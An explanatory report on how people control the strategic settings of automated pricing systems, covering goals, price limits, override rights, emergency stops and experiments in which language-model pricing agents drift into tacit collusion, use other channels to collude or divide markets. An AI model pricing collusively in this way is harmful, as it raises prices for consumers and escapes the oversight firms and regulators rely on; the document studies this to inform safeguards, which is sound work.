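# Human control over the strategic settings of automated pricing systems

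## Automated pricing systems and the settings people can control

Algorithmic pricing is the use of computer programs to set or recommend prices. Airlines have priced seats this way for decades, and over roughly the past ten years landlords, online retailers, ride-hailing platforms and some physical shops have started doing so too. Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, surveyed 71 pricing managers and found that 67.6% worked at firms that used a pricing algorithm for at least some products. This figure is rough because the researchers recruited through LinkedIn and a professional network for pricing specialists, most respondents worked at firms with more than 1,000 employees, and one of the survey's "yes" answers covered detailed rules that staff apply without software.

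Firms automate pricing largely because a program can reprice within minutes when demand or stock changes, and can do so for more products than any team could review. It can also fit prices more closely to demand. Calder-Wang and Kim, whose work Spann and colleagues review, found that apartment buildings with pricing software raised rents in booms and lowered them in busts, compared with buildings without it.

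People in a firm that uses automated pricing still make decisions, but mostly about how the program works, such as what it should maximise, how high it may set prices, and what it does when a competitor cuts a price. Strategic settings are choices like these, which affect many prices at once.

### From data to shelf

PepsiCo sets its regular prices in the United States and Mexico with the help of a program called PricingAI. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (Llenas, Salazar-Treviño and colleagues, 2026), written by PepsiCo employees, describes the program in enough detail to trace most of the process that sets a single price, such as that of a single-serve bag of crisps.

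The program uses weekly sales records for each product at each retailer, along with costs and, where PepsiCo has them, surveys that ask shoppers to choose between products at different prices. A statistical model uses this data to estimate elasticities, which are the percentage changes in a bag's sales when its own price or a neighbouring product's price rises by one percent. Prices in this trade seldom change, so there is little data on how any one bag sells at different prices, and the model pools evidence across brand, pack size, flavour and retailer. Analysts check the estimates before anyone uses them. They expect a one-percent price rise to cut sales by no more than 2.5%.

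An optimiser then searches for the combination of prices that best meets the user's chosen goal, which may be revenue, profit or a mix. It covers more than 40 product groups, including competitors' products. The search is not guaranteed to find the best combination, so the team runs up to ten searches with different configurations. The user also sets guardrails, which are fixed limits that override the model's output. PepsiCo's guardrails include sensible price gaps between pack sizes, lower and upper bounds on margin, market share and volume, and price points that shoppers notice, such as $1.99 for a single-serve item.

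Planners compare the resulting scenarios and can override individual prices before publication. PepsiCo publishes prices once or twice a year. Shops that control their own shelves can publish much faster. Spann and colleagues studied a chain of 225 gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums that had allowed only two price changes a year, because printing and swapping the tags took so much labour. Electronic shelf labels let the shops change prices at the press of a button. Each additional product category that a shop fitted with the labels raised the monthly probability of a price change by 1.8 percentage points.

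Customers' purchases at the new price become data for the next round. PepsiCo re-estimates its elasticities at each pricing cycle, starting from the previous estimates, which dampens sudden swings. But a program that always charges its current best guess produces no evidence about any other price. Wu and Zeevi (2026) observe in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* that virtually every good pricing method therefore estimates demand, charges the price that looks best, and varies it a little to learn.

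### Four kinds of system

Automated pricing systems differ most in how they turn data into a price. The simplest apply written rules, as does Amazon's *Automate pricing*, a free tool for independent sellers on its marketplace. A seller picks a reference, such as the lowest price on offer for the same product, and chooses to price below it, above it or level with it. The seller must also enter a minimum price, may enter a maximum, and can pause the rule at any time. Price updates usually take less than 15 minutes. Other written rules use only the seller's own results. One such rule, "win-continue, lose-reverse", keeps moving the price in the same direction while profit rises and reverses direction when profit falls. It was the method managers reported most often (29.7%) in the survey by Spann and colleagues.

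Forecast-then-optimise systems predict sales at each possible price and then calculate which price best serves a goal. PricingAI is one example, and *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes another at the fashion retailer Zalando. People choose the goal, the limits and the data, but they do not specify how the price should respond to a given event, because that follows from the fitted demand model.

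Reinforcement learning does not use a separate forecast. The program tries prices, records the reward (usually profit) and shifts towards the prices that have earned higher rewards. Q-learning, a simple form that many pricing studies use, estimates the long-run value of each price in each situation and updates its estimates after every round. The program learns its strategy through training, but a person sets the reward, the allowed prices, the information that defines a situation, the amount of experimentation and the weight on future profit.

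Pricing programs learn slowly when they start with no data. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets of trial-and-error learners and found that prices took a median of 600,000 rounds to settle, or about 17 years at one round every 15 minutes. Firms can shorten the wait by training on old data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes field experiments, begun in July 2018, in which Liu and colleagues set the real prices of thousands of products on Tmall, the Chinese online marketplace. They first trained the program on prices that specialists and rules had set earlier, because poor initial prices would have lost real money. There is less evidence of current commercial use. In the survey by Spann and colleagues, 13.5% of those who answered the question on methods named Q-learning, but the percentages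 suggest a total of about 37 answers, which makes this about five managers.

Whoever deploys a language-model pricing agent writes a prompt that states its goal. They also decide whether the model is given past prices in full or in summary, whether it is given competitors' prices, and how often it sets a new price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists long training as a practical barrier to Q-learning, and language-model agents don't need long training of their own.

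Commercial versions have appeared since 2025, mostly as advisers. In September 2025, Amazon upgraded its Seller Assistant, and the new version flags slow-moving stock, recommends which items to mark down and, according to Amazon, acts with the seller's permission (Amazon, 2025). Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* offers retailers a ready-made merchant agent that recommends prices from a store's own sales history, and a person approves any change the agent proposes unprompted. Shazal and Koen (2026), in *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, report that agents of this family are in production with Anthropic's customers and that some manage inventory and pricing, though this is a vendor's account of its own product. They advise having the agent call the systems a firm already runs, so a language model may well sit on top of a forecast or a set of written rules,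 and the firm can then have two layers of settings to manage.

### Settings and single prices

A planner who marks down one bag of crisps changes one number. A planner who switches PricingAI's goal from profit to revenue changes the recommendation for every product group, and the choice stays in force until someone revisits it. On Amazon's tool a changed rule reaches every product assigned to it within about an hour. Six settings have this reach:

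- the goal, meaning the quantity the system maximises
- the price range, from the lowest price the system may charge (the floor) to the highest (the ceiling)
- the reaction to competitors' prices, or reaction rule, which a person may write or the system may learn
- the speed, meaning how often the system may reprice and how far a price may move at once
- the data, including who supplies them
- the right to override, meaning who may replace the system's price with another, and when

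Firms differ on all of these settings. Of the managers who told Spann and colleagues what their algorithms take in, 75.7% named the firm's own costs and 56.8% named competitors' prices. Jean-Manuel Izaret, a pricing specialist at Boston Consulting Group, told the researchers that his firm excludes all variables about customers' identity from its algorithms. Some firms, such as landlords who use RealPage's rent software, get their data and much of the rest of the package from an outside vendor.

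The right to override depends on how the firm arranges the work. In the most cautious arrangement, the program recommends a price, which a person can accept or change before it takes effect. PricingAI and Anthropic's merchant agent work this way. Under automatic pricing with override, prices take effect without approval and a person can override them afterwards, as with Amazon's tool. A feature called auto-accept, which puts recommended prices into effect without approval of each one, can move a firm from the first arrangement to the second without any change to the model. Under full delegation, people set the limits and the system sets every price for a period, with no override.

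Spann and colleagues' questionnaire makes similar distinctions. Managers with "final authority" finalise the algorithm's suggestions, those with "partial involvement" spot-check and adjust them, and under "programming only" managers write the rules but do not adjust the prices. The options at either end are for firms where no human is involved and firms that use no algorithm.

### Why firms keep people in charge

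One reason for people to control these settings is that automated systems can make pricing errors. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a language-model agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and The Decoder reported that it had full control over what to sell and at what price. The shop lost money, partly because employees goaded the agent into selling metal cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model now several generations old, so the episode is weak evidence of how current models would behave. It still shows how a price can go wrong when customers can talk to the system that sets it.

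Reputation matters more to the pricing executives whom Spann and colleagues interviewed. One of them said that customers rarely complain that a price is high, but do complain that it is higher than yesterday's or higher than someone else's. The burger chain Wendy's ran into this problem when the press described its plans for varying prices as surge pricing. Firms also face legal risk. In 2018 the European Commission fined four electronics makers, including Asus and Philips, for holding online retailers to minimum prices, using software that tracked what each retailer charged. Some managers are also reluctant to give up control. Those who saw pricing algorithms as black boxes that reduced their say tended to work at firms that used the algorithms less.

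The executives thought algorithms were more likely to set off price wars than to keep prices high, and one described the behaviour he had seen so far as "deflationary more than inflationary". Economists and competition authorities have instead focused on the danger that algorithms will keep prices high. Either outcome is possible between the same two sellers.

### Two sellers and two benchmark prices

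Suppose two sellers offer similar products and have no costs. When seller 1 charges p1 and seller 2 charges p2, seller 1 sells

q1 = 12 − 2p1 + p2

units, and seller 2's demand is the same with the labels swapped. If seller 1 raises its price by 1 it loses two units, one of which goes to the rival.

Seller 1's profit is p1(12 − 2p1 + p2). With p2 held fixed, profit is highest where 12 − 4p1 + p2 = 0, which gives seller 1's best reply, p1 = 3 + p2/4. Seller 2's best reply is p2 = 3 + p1/4. Both conditions hold only when p1 = p2 = 4. Each seller then sells 12 − 8 + 4 = 8 units and earns 32. Four is the competitive price, or one-shot Nash equilibrium, because neither seller gains by changing its own price alone in a single round.

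If the two act as one firm and both charge p, each sells 12 − p units. Their combined profit, 2p(12 − p), is highest at p = 6, where each sells 6 units and earns 36. This is the joint-profit price, which a cartel would choose. Any price above 4 is supracompetitive.

Wu and Zeevi use the same kind of demand for any number of sellers. For two identical sellers who each sell a − b × (own price) + c × (rival's price), their formulas reduce to a competitive price of a/(2b − c) and a price of a/(2b − 2c) that maximizes joint profit. The two prices are equal when c is zero, because the sellers do not compete, and the gap between them grows as the products become closer substitutes.

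| Seller 1 charges | Seller 2 charges | Units sold (1 and 2) | Profit (1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 and 8 | 32 and 32 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 and 6 | 36 and 36 |
| 4.50 | 6 | 9 and 4.5 | 40.50 and 27 |

In a single round, the sellers cannot sustain a price of 6, because the best reply to 6 is 4.50, which earns the undercutting seller 40.50 and leaves the other with 27. Now suppose they compete repeatedly, and each charges 6 as long as the other does but returns to 4 permanently after any cut. A seller who undercuts earns an extra 4.50 in profit once and loses 4 in every later round. Undercutting is profitable only for a seller who values each round's profit at less than 9/17 (about 53%) of the same profit one round earlier. Two sellers more patient than that can both stay at 6 without communicating.

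In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. A cartel reaches the same price by agreeing on it, which competition law forbids. Spann and colleagues note that authorities have a much harder case when the sellers have not agreed on anything.

Prices can also settle above the competitive level without any threat of retaliation. Wu and Zeevi simulated two sellers whose programs did not observe each other's prices and experimented less and less over time. One run ended near the competitive price, one near the price that maximizes joint profit, and one in between. In their analysis, prices converge to the competitive level if both sellers keep experimenting.

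Patient sellers do not always end up at 6 either. The theory of repeated games establishes that 4, 6 and many prices between them can last, but, as Bichler and colleagues stress, it does not predict which of them a given pair of programs will reach. Their simulations with language models suggest that the outcome depends partly on the settings. When agents faced copies of themselves, those that posted a price every round from the full record of past prices, including rivals' prices, could keep prices above the competitive level. Agents that revised their pricing only periodically, from summaries of their own profits, moved towards that level. The wording of the prompt mattered too. In the simulated markets of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a plain instruction to avoid collusion, with no guidance on how, pushed most pairs of agents below the competitive price and almost down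 to cost.

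## The goal given to the system

An automated pricing system maximises whatever measure people set as its goal, and anything they leave out of that measure has no effect on its prices. Besides profit or revenue, the goal might be occupancy for a landlord or market share for a firm entering a new market. These goals can lead to very different prices in the same market.

Each of the two sellers in the previous section sells 12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price) units and has no costs, and two systems that maximise profit settle at a price of 4. A system that maximises units sold will charge the lowest price allowed, because every cut adds sales. A system with an occupancy goal will keep cutting its price until the building is full or the price reaches the floor. Maximising revenue leads to the same price as maximising profit here only because the sellers have no costs. If each unit cost 1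 to supply, two profit-maximising systems would settle at 4.67 and each seller would make a profit of 26.89. Two revenue-maximising systems would still settle at 4, and each seller would make a profit of 24.

A firm can also tell its system to maximize profit subject to a sales target. Suppose costs are zero again and each system must sell at least 9 units. The price falls from 4 to 3, the highest price at which both systems meet the target. If demand then weakens so that each seller sells one unit fewer at any given pair of prices, the price falls again, from 3 to 2. Without targets, the same drop in demand would have lowered the price only from 4 to 3.67.

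### A bonus or a penalty on each sale

A firm can also reward sales directly in the system's goal by adding a fixed amount to profit for every unit sold. If both firms add 1 per unit, seller 1's system maximises (p1 + 1)(12 − 2p1 + p2). Its best reply changes from p1 = 3 + p2/4 to p1 = 2.5 + p2/4, and the competitive price falls from 4 to 3.33. If both firms subtract 1 per unit instead, the best reply becomes p1 = 3.5 + p2/4 and the price rises to 4.67. In general, if both firms subtract s per unit, the competitive price is 4 + 2s/3.

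| Goal of both systems | Price | Units each | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, selling at least 9 units | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Profit plus 1 per unit | 3.33 | 8.67 | 28.89 |
| Profit | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Profit minus 1 per unit | 4.67 | 7.33 | 34.22 |
| Profit minus 3 per unit | 6 | 6 | 36 |

With a penalty of 3, the two systems reach the joint-profit price in a single round. Each maximises its own goal, and neither needs a record of past prices or a threat of retaliation.

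A penalty can raise a seller's profit even if no other seller adopts one. If seller 1's system maximises profit minus 0.54 per unit sold and seller 2's maximises plain profit, seller 1 charges 4.29 and seller 2 raises its price by less, to 4.07. Seller 1's actual profit rises from 32 to 32.14. Seller 2 gains more, earning 33.15 without changing its system's goal.

An owner who cares only about profit can earn more by giving a manager a different goal, because that goal changes how rivals respond. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers (1985), and later Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), analysed it in firms whose owners hire managers and decide what to reward them for. When firms compete on price, the owner benefits from a goal that discourages sales, since a rival responds to a higher price by raising its own. A goal that rewards sales is better for the owner when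 firms compete on quantity, since a rival responds to higher output by cutting back.

The gain depends on the rival's response. If seller 2 does not know that seller 1 has changed its goal, it keeps charging 4, and seller 1 earns 31.84 at its higher price, less than before. Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract before choosing a price. Sellers who reprice often can do without this knowledge, because a rival's system can respond to the prices themselves, but the higher price must last long enough for the rival to follow it. Seller 1 must also keep its new goal after the rival follows, even though returning to plain profit would earn it 32.29 until seller 2 lowered its price again. A goal that someone can change quietly at any time is therefore a weak commitment.

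If the two owners choose their penalties separately, each sets about 0.55 per unit and the price settles at 4.36, less than a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price of 6. They could reach 6 only by choosing a penalty of 3 together, and that arrangement would be fragile because an owner who returned to plain profit while the other kept the penalty would earn 38.72 instead of 36.

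### The weight on future profit

A goal also needs a time horizon, which depends on the weight given to future profit. Economists call this weight the discount factor. At 0.95, next round's profit counts for 95% as much as this round's, and at 0 it counts for nothing.

The weight limits how high a price the threat of retaliation can support. In the running example, a price of 6 needs a weight of at least 0.53 from both sellers. A price of 5 needs only 0.27, because undercutting a rival at 5 earns an extra 1.13 once and costs 3 in every later round. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* proves that the required weight always rises with the price the sellers try to hold.

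Ordinary interest rates barely lower the weight a pricing system gives to future profit. A firm that discounts profit at 10% a year and reprices daily has a weight of 0.9997 per round, so a low weight has to be a deliberate choice.

The same paper tests the setting on language-model agents. Each agent's prompt included the weight, and pairs of agents running on an open DeepSeek model competed in a market with a competitive price of $1.47 and a joint-profit price of $1.92. Two agents with a weight of 0.95 settled at $1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price, and two with a weight of 0 settled at the competitive price. When one agent had a weight of 0.95 and the other had a weight of 0, the price was $1.62. The agents followed the setting only roughly, since the theory predicts a price of $1.47 in that case because the threat works only if both sellers are patient.

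### Learning settings

Systems that learn by trial and error also have settings that govern how they learn. The learning rate determines how far one new result shifts an estimate. If a program values a price at 30 and the latest result points to 40, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 31 and a rate of 1 moves it to 40. The exploration rate is the share of rounds in which the program tries a random price. Memory is the record of the past that the program can use to choose its next price. A program that keeps no record of its rival's prices cannot identify a price cut and retaliate against it.

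*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that a low learning rate keeps a program steady when results are noisy but makes it slow to find good prices. For one standard method, which gradually shifts probability towards prices that have paid well, a good rate is √(ln k / n), where k is the number of possible prices and n is the number of rounds. With 100 prices, this gives about 0.02 for 10,000 rounds and about 0.21 for 100 rounds, so the right setting depends on how long the firm expects the program to run.

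The learning method also affects how far a rival can exploit the program. Some methods guarantee only that the program will do about as well as the best single price in hindsight. Hartline reviews proofs that a clever rival can steer such a program and earn more than it could by committing to a price in advance, which earns at most 32.14 in the running example. Stricter methods guarantee that the program could not have gained by replacing one of its prices with another in every round where it charged that price. A rival cannot earn the extra profit against these methods.

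Because each seller's learning settings affect the other's profit, choosing them is a game between the people who configure the programs. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) simulated this game in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*. Two designers each chose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a weight on future profit for a Q-learning program. They could not choose its memory, and every program responded only to its rival's last price. The programs then set whole-number prices from 0 to 6 for 40,000 rounds, in a market where the cheaper seller serves every customer. Each designer's payoff was the average profit over all rounds, including the early ones when the programs were still learning. Each setting had ten possible values, which made a million pairs of designs, and the researchers simulated each pair 40 times.

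A study of pricing programs found one pair of designs that neither designer would want to change alone. Both designers choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a weight on future profit of 0.22. The programs then pick a random price in more than a quarter of rounds, and profits end up only slightly above the competitive level. A weight of 0.22 is also too low for the threat of retaliation to sustain a price of 3, which maximizes joint profit in this market. That would take a weight of at least 0.44, even if one price cut wiped out all later profit.

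Designers who coordinate can do better. The researchers looked for pairs of designs that could not be changed to benefit one designer without hurting the other. In every such pair, one program learned fast, explored often and gave future profit a high weight, while the other learned slowly, explored little, gave future profit a low weight and earned more.

Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strongly collusive prices require designers to coordinate their settings, and that the law should treat this coordination as explicit collusion. They propose that firms under investigation should have to show that they tuned their algorithms for their own profit alone. They also suggest a way to screen two sellers' price records. If both designers chose their settings selfishly, prices should be noisy, similar for both sellers and close to the bottom of the range. A regulator could simulate such prices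 and measure how much the sellers' actual prices differ from them.

The screen would flag many innocent firms. Two shops that each keep the same price for six months would fail it, because their prices have no noise. Carissimo and colleagues list ordinary competitive pricing as one possible explanation for steady prices. They also acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows which pricing algorithms the companies use.

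Inferring from high prices that the designers coordinated has problems too. Designers in the simulation could choose only constant exploration rates, whereas exploration fades over time in the best-known Q-learning experiments, by Calvano and co-authors. The payoff also counts every costly experiment as a loss in live trading, but a firm can avoid much of that cost by training its program on old sales data, as Liu and colleagues did on Tmall.

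High prices can also arise when two firms choose the same standard learning method. Bichler and colleagues paired seven such methods with one another and with themselves, in a market where the cheaper seller takes all the demand. After 10 million rounds, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings had reached the competitive region. But when both sellers used UCB, a textbook method that favours options whose payoff is still uncertain, prices were still close to the ceiling, even though each seller learned only from its own profits. Either seller could have gained by undercutting, so a designer who tuned the program against its rival would have moved away from these prices, as Carissimo and colleagues would predict. Two firms that each installed UCB and did not adjust it would keep prices high without any agreement.

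### Instructions in words

A language-model agent's goal is a written description rather than a formula, and small changes to the description can move prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) began this line of research. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received its instructions, its unit cost, both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, and the notes it had written for itself the round before. The notes matter because the model keeps no memory between calls. In a test with a single seller, all 12 runs with notes reached the most profitable price, but only 6 of 12 did when the researchers erased the notes after every round.

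The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars. The "profit wording" ended with an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The "volume wording" invited risky experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices ended above the competitive level of 1.47 under both. They averaged 1.69 under the volume wording and were higher under the profit wording, where some runs exceeded the joint-profit price of 1.92. The pattern held when demand varied randomly and when one seller had a better product.

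The agents' written plans differed in emphasis depending on the wording of the goal. Plans under the profit wording focused more on keeping prices where they were and avoiding price wars, while plans under the volume wording focused more on undercutting. The volume wording does not work by teaching the model something new. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, agents with either wording answered yes 20 times out of 20.

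To check whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to a round in finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set that round's price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, about 5% of the gap between cost and the joint-profit price. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. These effects are small, but each comes from changing the notes for a single round.

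Wording also affected profits in auctions. The researchers told some agents that lower bids mean lower payments and others that higher bids win more often. With two bidders in each auction, agents given the first hint earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, and agents given the second earned 0.6%.

Several later experiments used the same demand formula, with the same competitive and joint-profit prices, so their results are easy to compare.

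| Experiment | Model | Instruction to both agents | Runs | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | GPT-4 | Volume wording | 21 | 1.69 |
| Fish and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Profit wording | 21 | 1.79 |
| *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Profit wording | 7 | 1.73 |
| *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Volume wording | 7 | 1.40 |
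| *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | GPT-5-mini | Weight of 0.95 on future profit | 5 | 2.31 |
| *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | GPT-5-mini | Weight of 0 on future profit | 5 | 1.05 |

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, in February 2026 and found that the profit wording still led to prices well above the competitive level, as it had with GPT-4. The volume wording had a stronger effect on DeepSeek-V3.1 than on GPT-4 and lowered prices below the competitive level. Firms that reuse a prompt with a new model can't assume it will have the same effect on prices.

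GPT-5-mini did poorly on the goal in its prompt at both weights. The agents that put weight on the future priced too high. The demand formula implies that two sellers who both charge 2.31 each earn only about 7% more than at the competitive price, and about 29% less than at 1.92. The agents with no weight on the future priced too low, just above their unit cost of 1. An agent facing a rival at 1.05 could have more than tripled its profit for that round by charging about 1.33. There were only five runs for each setting, but both errors are large.

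Describing patience in words may be less effective than stating it as a number. Fish and colleagues changed the volume wording to say that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price was 1.685, almost the same as before, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. The new wording rules out very little, because an agent with a weight of 0.95 on the next round also prefers profit sooner, and that weight is high enough to support collusion in theory.

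These experiments also suggest that high prices need not imply coordinated designers. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the profit wording with one given the volume wording, the second earned more. A selfish seller might therefore choose the volume wording, although a better test would compare what that seller earns with each wording against the same rival. If both sellers chose it, their GPT-4 agents would still have charged an average of 1.69, nearly halfway from the competitive price to the joint-profit price, even though neither seller had coordinated with the other or asked for high prices. Asking the model directly would have taught a seller little, since in October 2024 ChatGPT responded to the researchers that it would not help sellers collude.

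The agents in these markets could communicate only through prices, but real agents may have other channels. Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, an AI-testing company, in which agents used other channels to collude. Agents can also avoid competing without matching prices. In the simulations in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to produce and ended up dividing the markets between them.

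Firms and regulators can try to correct the goal by adding a warning to the prompt or by changing the profit figure that the agent receives. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* compares the two approaches, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the profit wording. A warning that the market was being monitored lowered the average price from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of the seven runs stayed above the competitive price. In other runs, the experimenter left the prompt unchanged and reduced each agent's reported profit by a penalty that grew with how far and how long its price stayed above the competitive level. The average price fell to 1.51, and three of seven runs stayed above the competitive price. The agents' plans contained no clear sign that they had recognised the penalty. The experimenter calculated the penalty from the market's exact competitive price, which a regulator would have to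 estimate.

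## The price range and the emergency stop

A price range limits the prices a pricing system can set without changing its objective, whereas warnings and penalties are meant to change the objective. Amazon's tool for independent sellers requires a minimum price, and other vendors offer more kinds of limit. *Are the Machines in Control of Dynamic Pricing?*, Quicklizard's account of its own pricing software for retailers, lists minimum and maximum margins, a limit on how often prices change, and a band around competitors' prices.

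### How firms calculate the limits

A price floor is usually based on cost. In *Listing deactivated due to potential pricing error*, a thread on Amazon's forum for sellers, an Amazon employee gives the formula as item cost plus Amazon's fees plus the minimum profit the seller wants. If the fee is a percentage of the price, the seller can find the floor by dividing the cost plus the minimum profit by one minus the fee rate. With a cost of $10, a minimum profit of $2 and a fee of 15%, the floor is 12 / 0.85, or $14.12.

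Margin limits work similarly. A margin is the share of the price that remains after cost, so a minimum margin of 25% on an item that costs $12 sets a floor of $12 / 0.75, or $16. Other limits start from the item's last price, say $20 yesterday, or from a competitor's price, say $18.

| Limit | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Margin between 25% and 50% | $16.00 | $24.00 |
| At most 5% away from yesterday's price | $19.00 | $21.00 |
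| Within 10% of the competitor's price | $16.20 | $19.80 |

Only prices from $19.00 to $19.80 satisfy all three. If the competitor cuts its price to $15, the band around that price runs from $13.50 to $16.50, and no price satisfies both the band and the daily limit. The firm has to decide in advance which limit takes priority. If the daily limit takes priority, the price falls by 5% a day and enters the band on the fourth day.

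A limit of 5% a day on price rises still allows a 41% rise in a week because the changes compound, so a firm that wants to rule out such a rise also needs a weekly limit. Limits can be hard or soft. A system can never cross a hard limit but may cross a soft one under stated conditions. RealPage's rent software has combined a hard floor with a soft ceiling.

### What the system does at a limit

The simplest response to a price outside the range is clipping, in which the system charges the nearest limit. It can also keep the previous price, ask a person, or withdraw the product from sale. According to the help page *Potential pricing errors* from Repricer.com, a company that sells repricing software, Amazon deactivates a listing when the price falls outside the range the seller entered on Amazon's site. If the seller entered no range, Amazon decides whether the price looks wrong.

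Repricer.com and Amazon each have a minimum and maximum price for a product, and changing one range does not change the other. Repricer.com's range includes postage, but Amazon's does not. If a seller charges £3 for postage and enters a minimum of £10 in both places, the repricer sends Amazon an item price of £7 when it reaches its floor. That is below Amazon's minimum, so the listing disappears.

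A floor can also become the normal price. One seller complained in the forum thread *Automate pricing going straight to minimum price* that Amazon's tool had priced a new item at its £35.99 minimum although the next cheapest offer was £45.99. The thread has no authoritative explanation, and one complaint is weak evidence. Still, a seller should set the floor at a price they would be content to accept for the whole stock.

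### A $23 million book and a penny sale

In April 2011, a member of a biology laboratory tried to buy a textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, and found two new copies on Amazon for more than $1.7 million each. Michael Eisen, the head of the laboratory, worked out the cause by checking the page every day, and described it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each cycle multiplied both prices by about 1.27.

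The price peaked on 18 April at the figure in Eisen's title. The next day one seller's price dropped to $106.23, and the other followed at $134.97. At 27% a day, the climb from $134.97 to the peak takes about 51 days, so probably nobody at either firm looked at the price for weeks. A price ceiling at either firm would have stopped both prices from climbing. If the higher-priced seller had set a ceiling of $150, the other's price would have settled at $149.75. A 5% limit on daily increases would only have made the climb take about eight months.

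The 2011 sellers probably lost little, since nobody buys a textbook at that price. Errors that set prices too low can cost sellers much more. On Friday 12 December 2014, between 7pm and 8pm, a fault in the program RepricerExpress cut prices on Amazon's UK site to as little as a penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that one video games retailer had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods for which customers had paid £146.59. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but sellers bore the loss on those already shipped. One merchant quoted in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* claimed to have lost £100,000 of stock within two hours.

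Accounts of the cause differ. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) described a self-reinforcing loop that cut prices to a penny. Channel 4 News reported the same day that the cause was still unclear. According to Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?*, the software was never supposed to price below the seller's minimum, but that safeguard failed. The vendor said the program had sent incorrect prices to Amazon, which fits a failed safeguard better than a price war.

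If so, the sellers had floors and lost money anyway, because the same program both proposed the price and checked it. A second check has to run outside that program. Amazon had one, but sellers could opt out of it. EcommerceBytes reported that in the week before the fault, Amazon had told UK sellers that from 14 January 2015 they would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product or accept Amazon's default rules.

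An emergency stop also needs a fallback price. A stop that only freezes prices leaves existing errors in place, though it prevents new ones. At 8pm that Friday, it would have held goods at a penny. RepricerExpress told clients late that evening that it was restoring the prices they had originally imported. Restoring earlier prices works if somebody has kept a recent copy and costs have not since risen above them.

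### Caps for emergencies

Unlike those two accidents, which the sellers didn't want, surge pricing during a disaster is a system working as its owner designed it. Uber raises fares when demand exceeds the supply of drivers, which happens during a hurricane just as it does on New Year's Eve. *Emergency in New York?* (Snyder, 2014) reported that Uber agreed to cap its prices in emergencies after it was accused of gouging passengers during Hurricane Sandy. The agreement with New York's attorney general covered "abnormal disruptions of the market", including severe weather and war. According to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*, it ran for three years and was based on a price-gouging law from the 1970s, when heating oil was getting more expensive.

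Associated Press' *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* (2014) describes the cap as the range of prices Uber charged in the preceding 60 days, excluding the three highest. If the highest fares in that period were 5, 4, 3.5 and 2.8 times the normal fare, the cap would be 2.8. Excluding the top three stops one exceptional night from setting the limit. But the company also chose those earlier prices, so frequent surges lead to a higher cap.

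Mediaite's *NYC Brokers Deal with Uber to Cap Surge Pricing, Warns Other Companies* reports that Uber's limit during winter storm Juno was 2.8 times the base fare, compared with as much as 9 times on other busy nights. View from the Wing's *Uber Agrees to End Surge Pricing During NY Emergencies* argues at length that a cap keeps drivers at home when people most need them. The argument has some force, since higher fares are meant to bring out more drivers, but a driver in the storm could still earn close to three times the usual fare. Either way, people have to decide when the cap applies, because a program that uses only data on demand and supply cannot distinguish a blizzard from a concert.

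### Price collars and kill functions on exchanges

Financial markets had to deal with runaway programs earlier and at higher speed. In the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to run price collars, which automatically block or cancel orders outside set price limits, both order by order and over a period of time. Firms must also limit the value, volume and number of orders. After a set number of repeated executions, a strategy must shut off automatically until a designated staff member turns it back on.

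The same regulation requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders at every venue. To cancel orders selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each one. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. A firm may still send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances, and after its risk managers have checked it and a named person has approved it.

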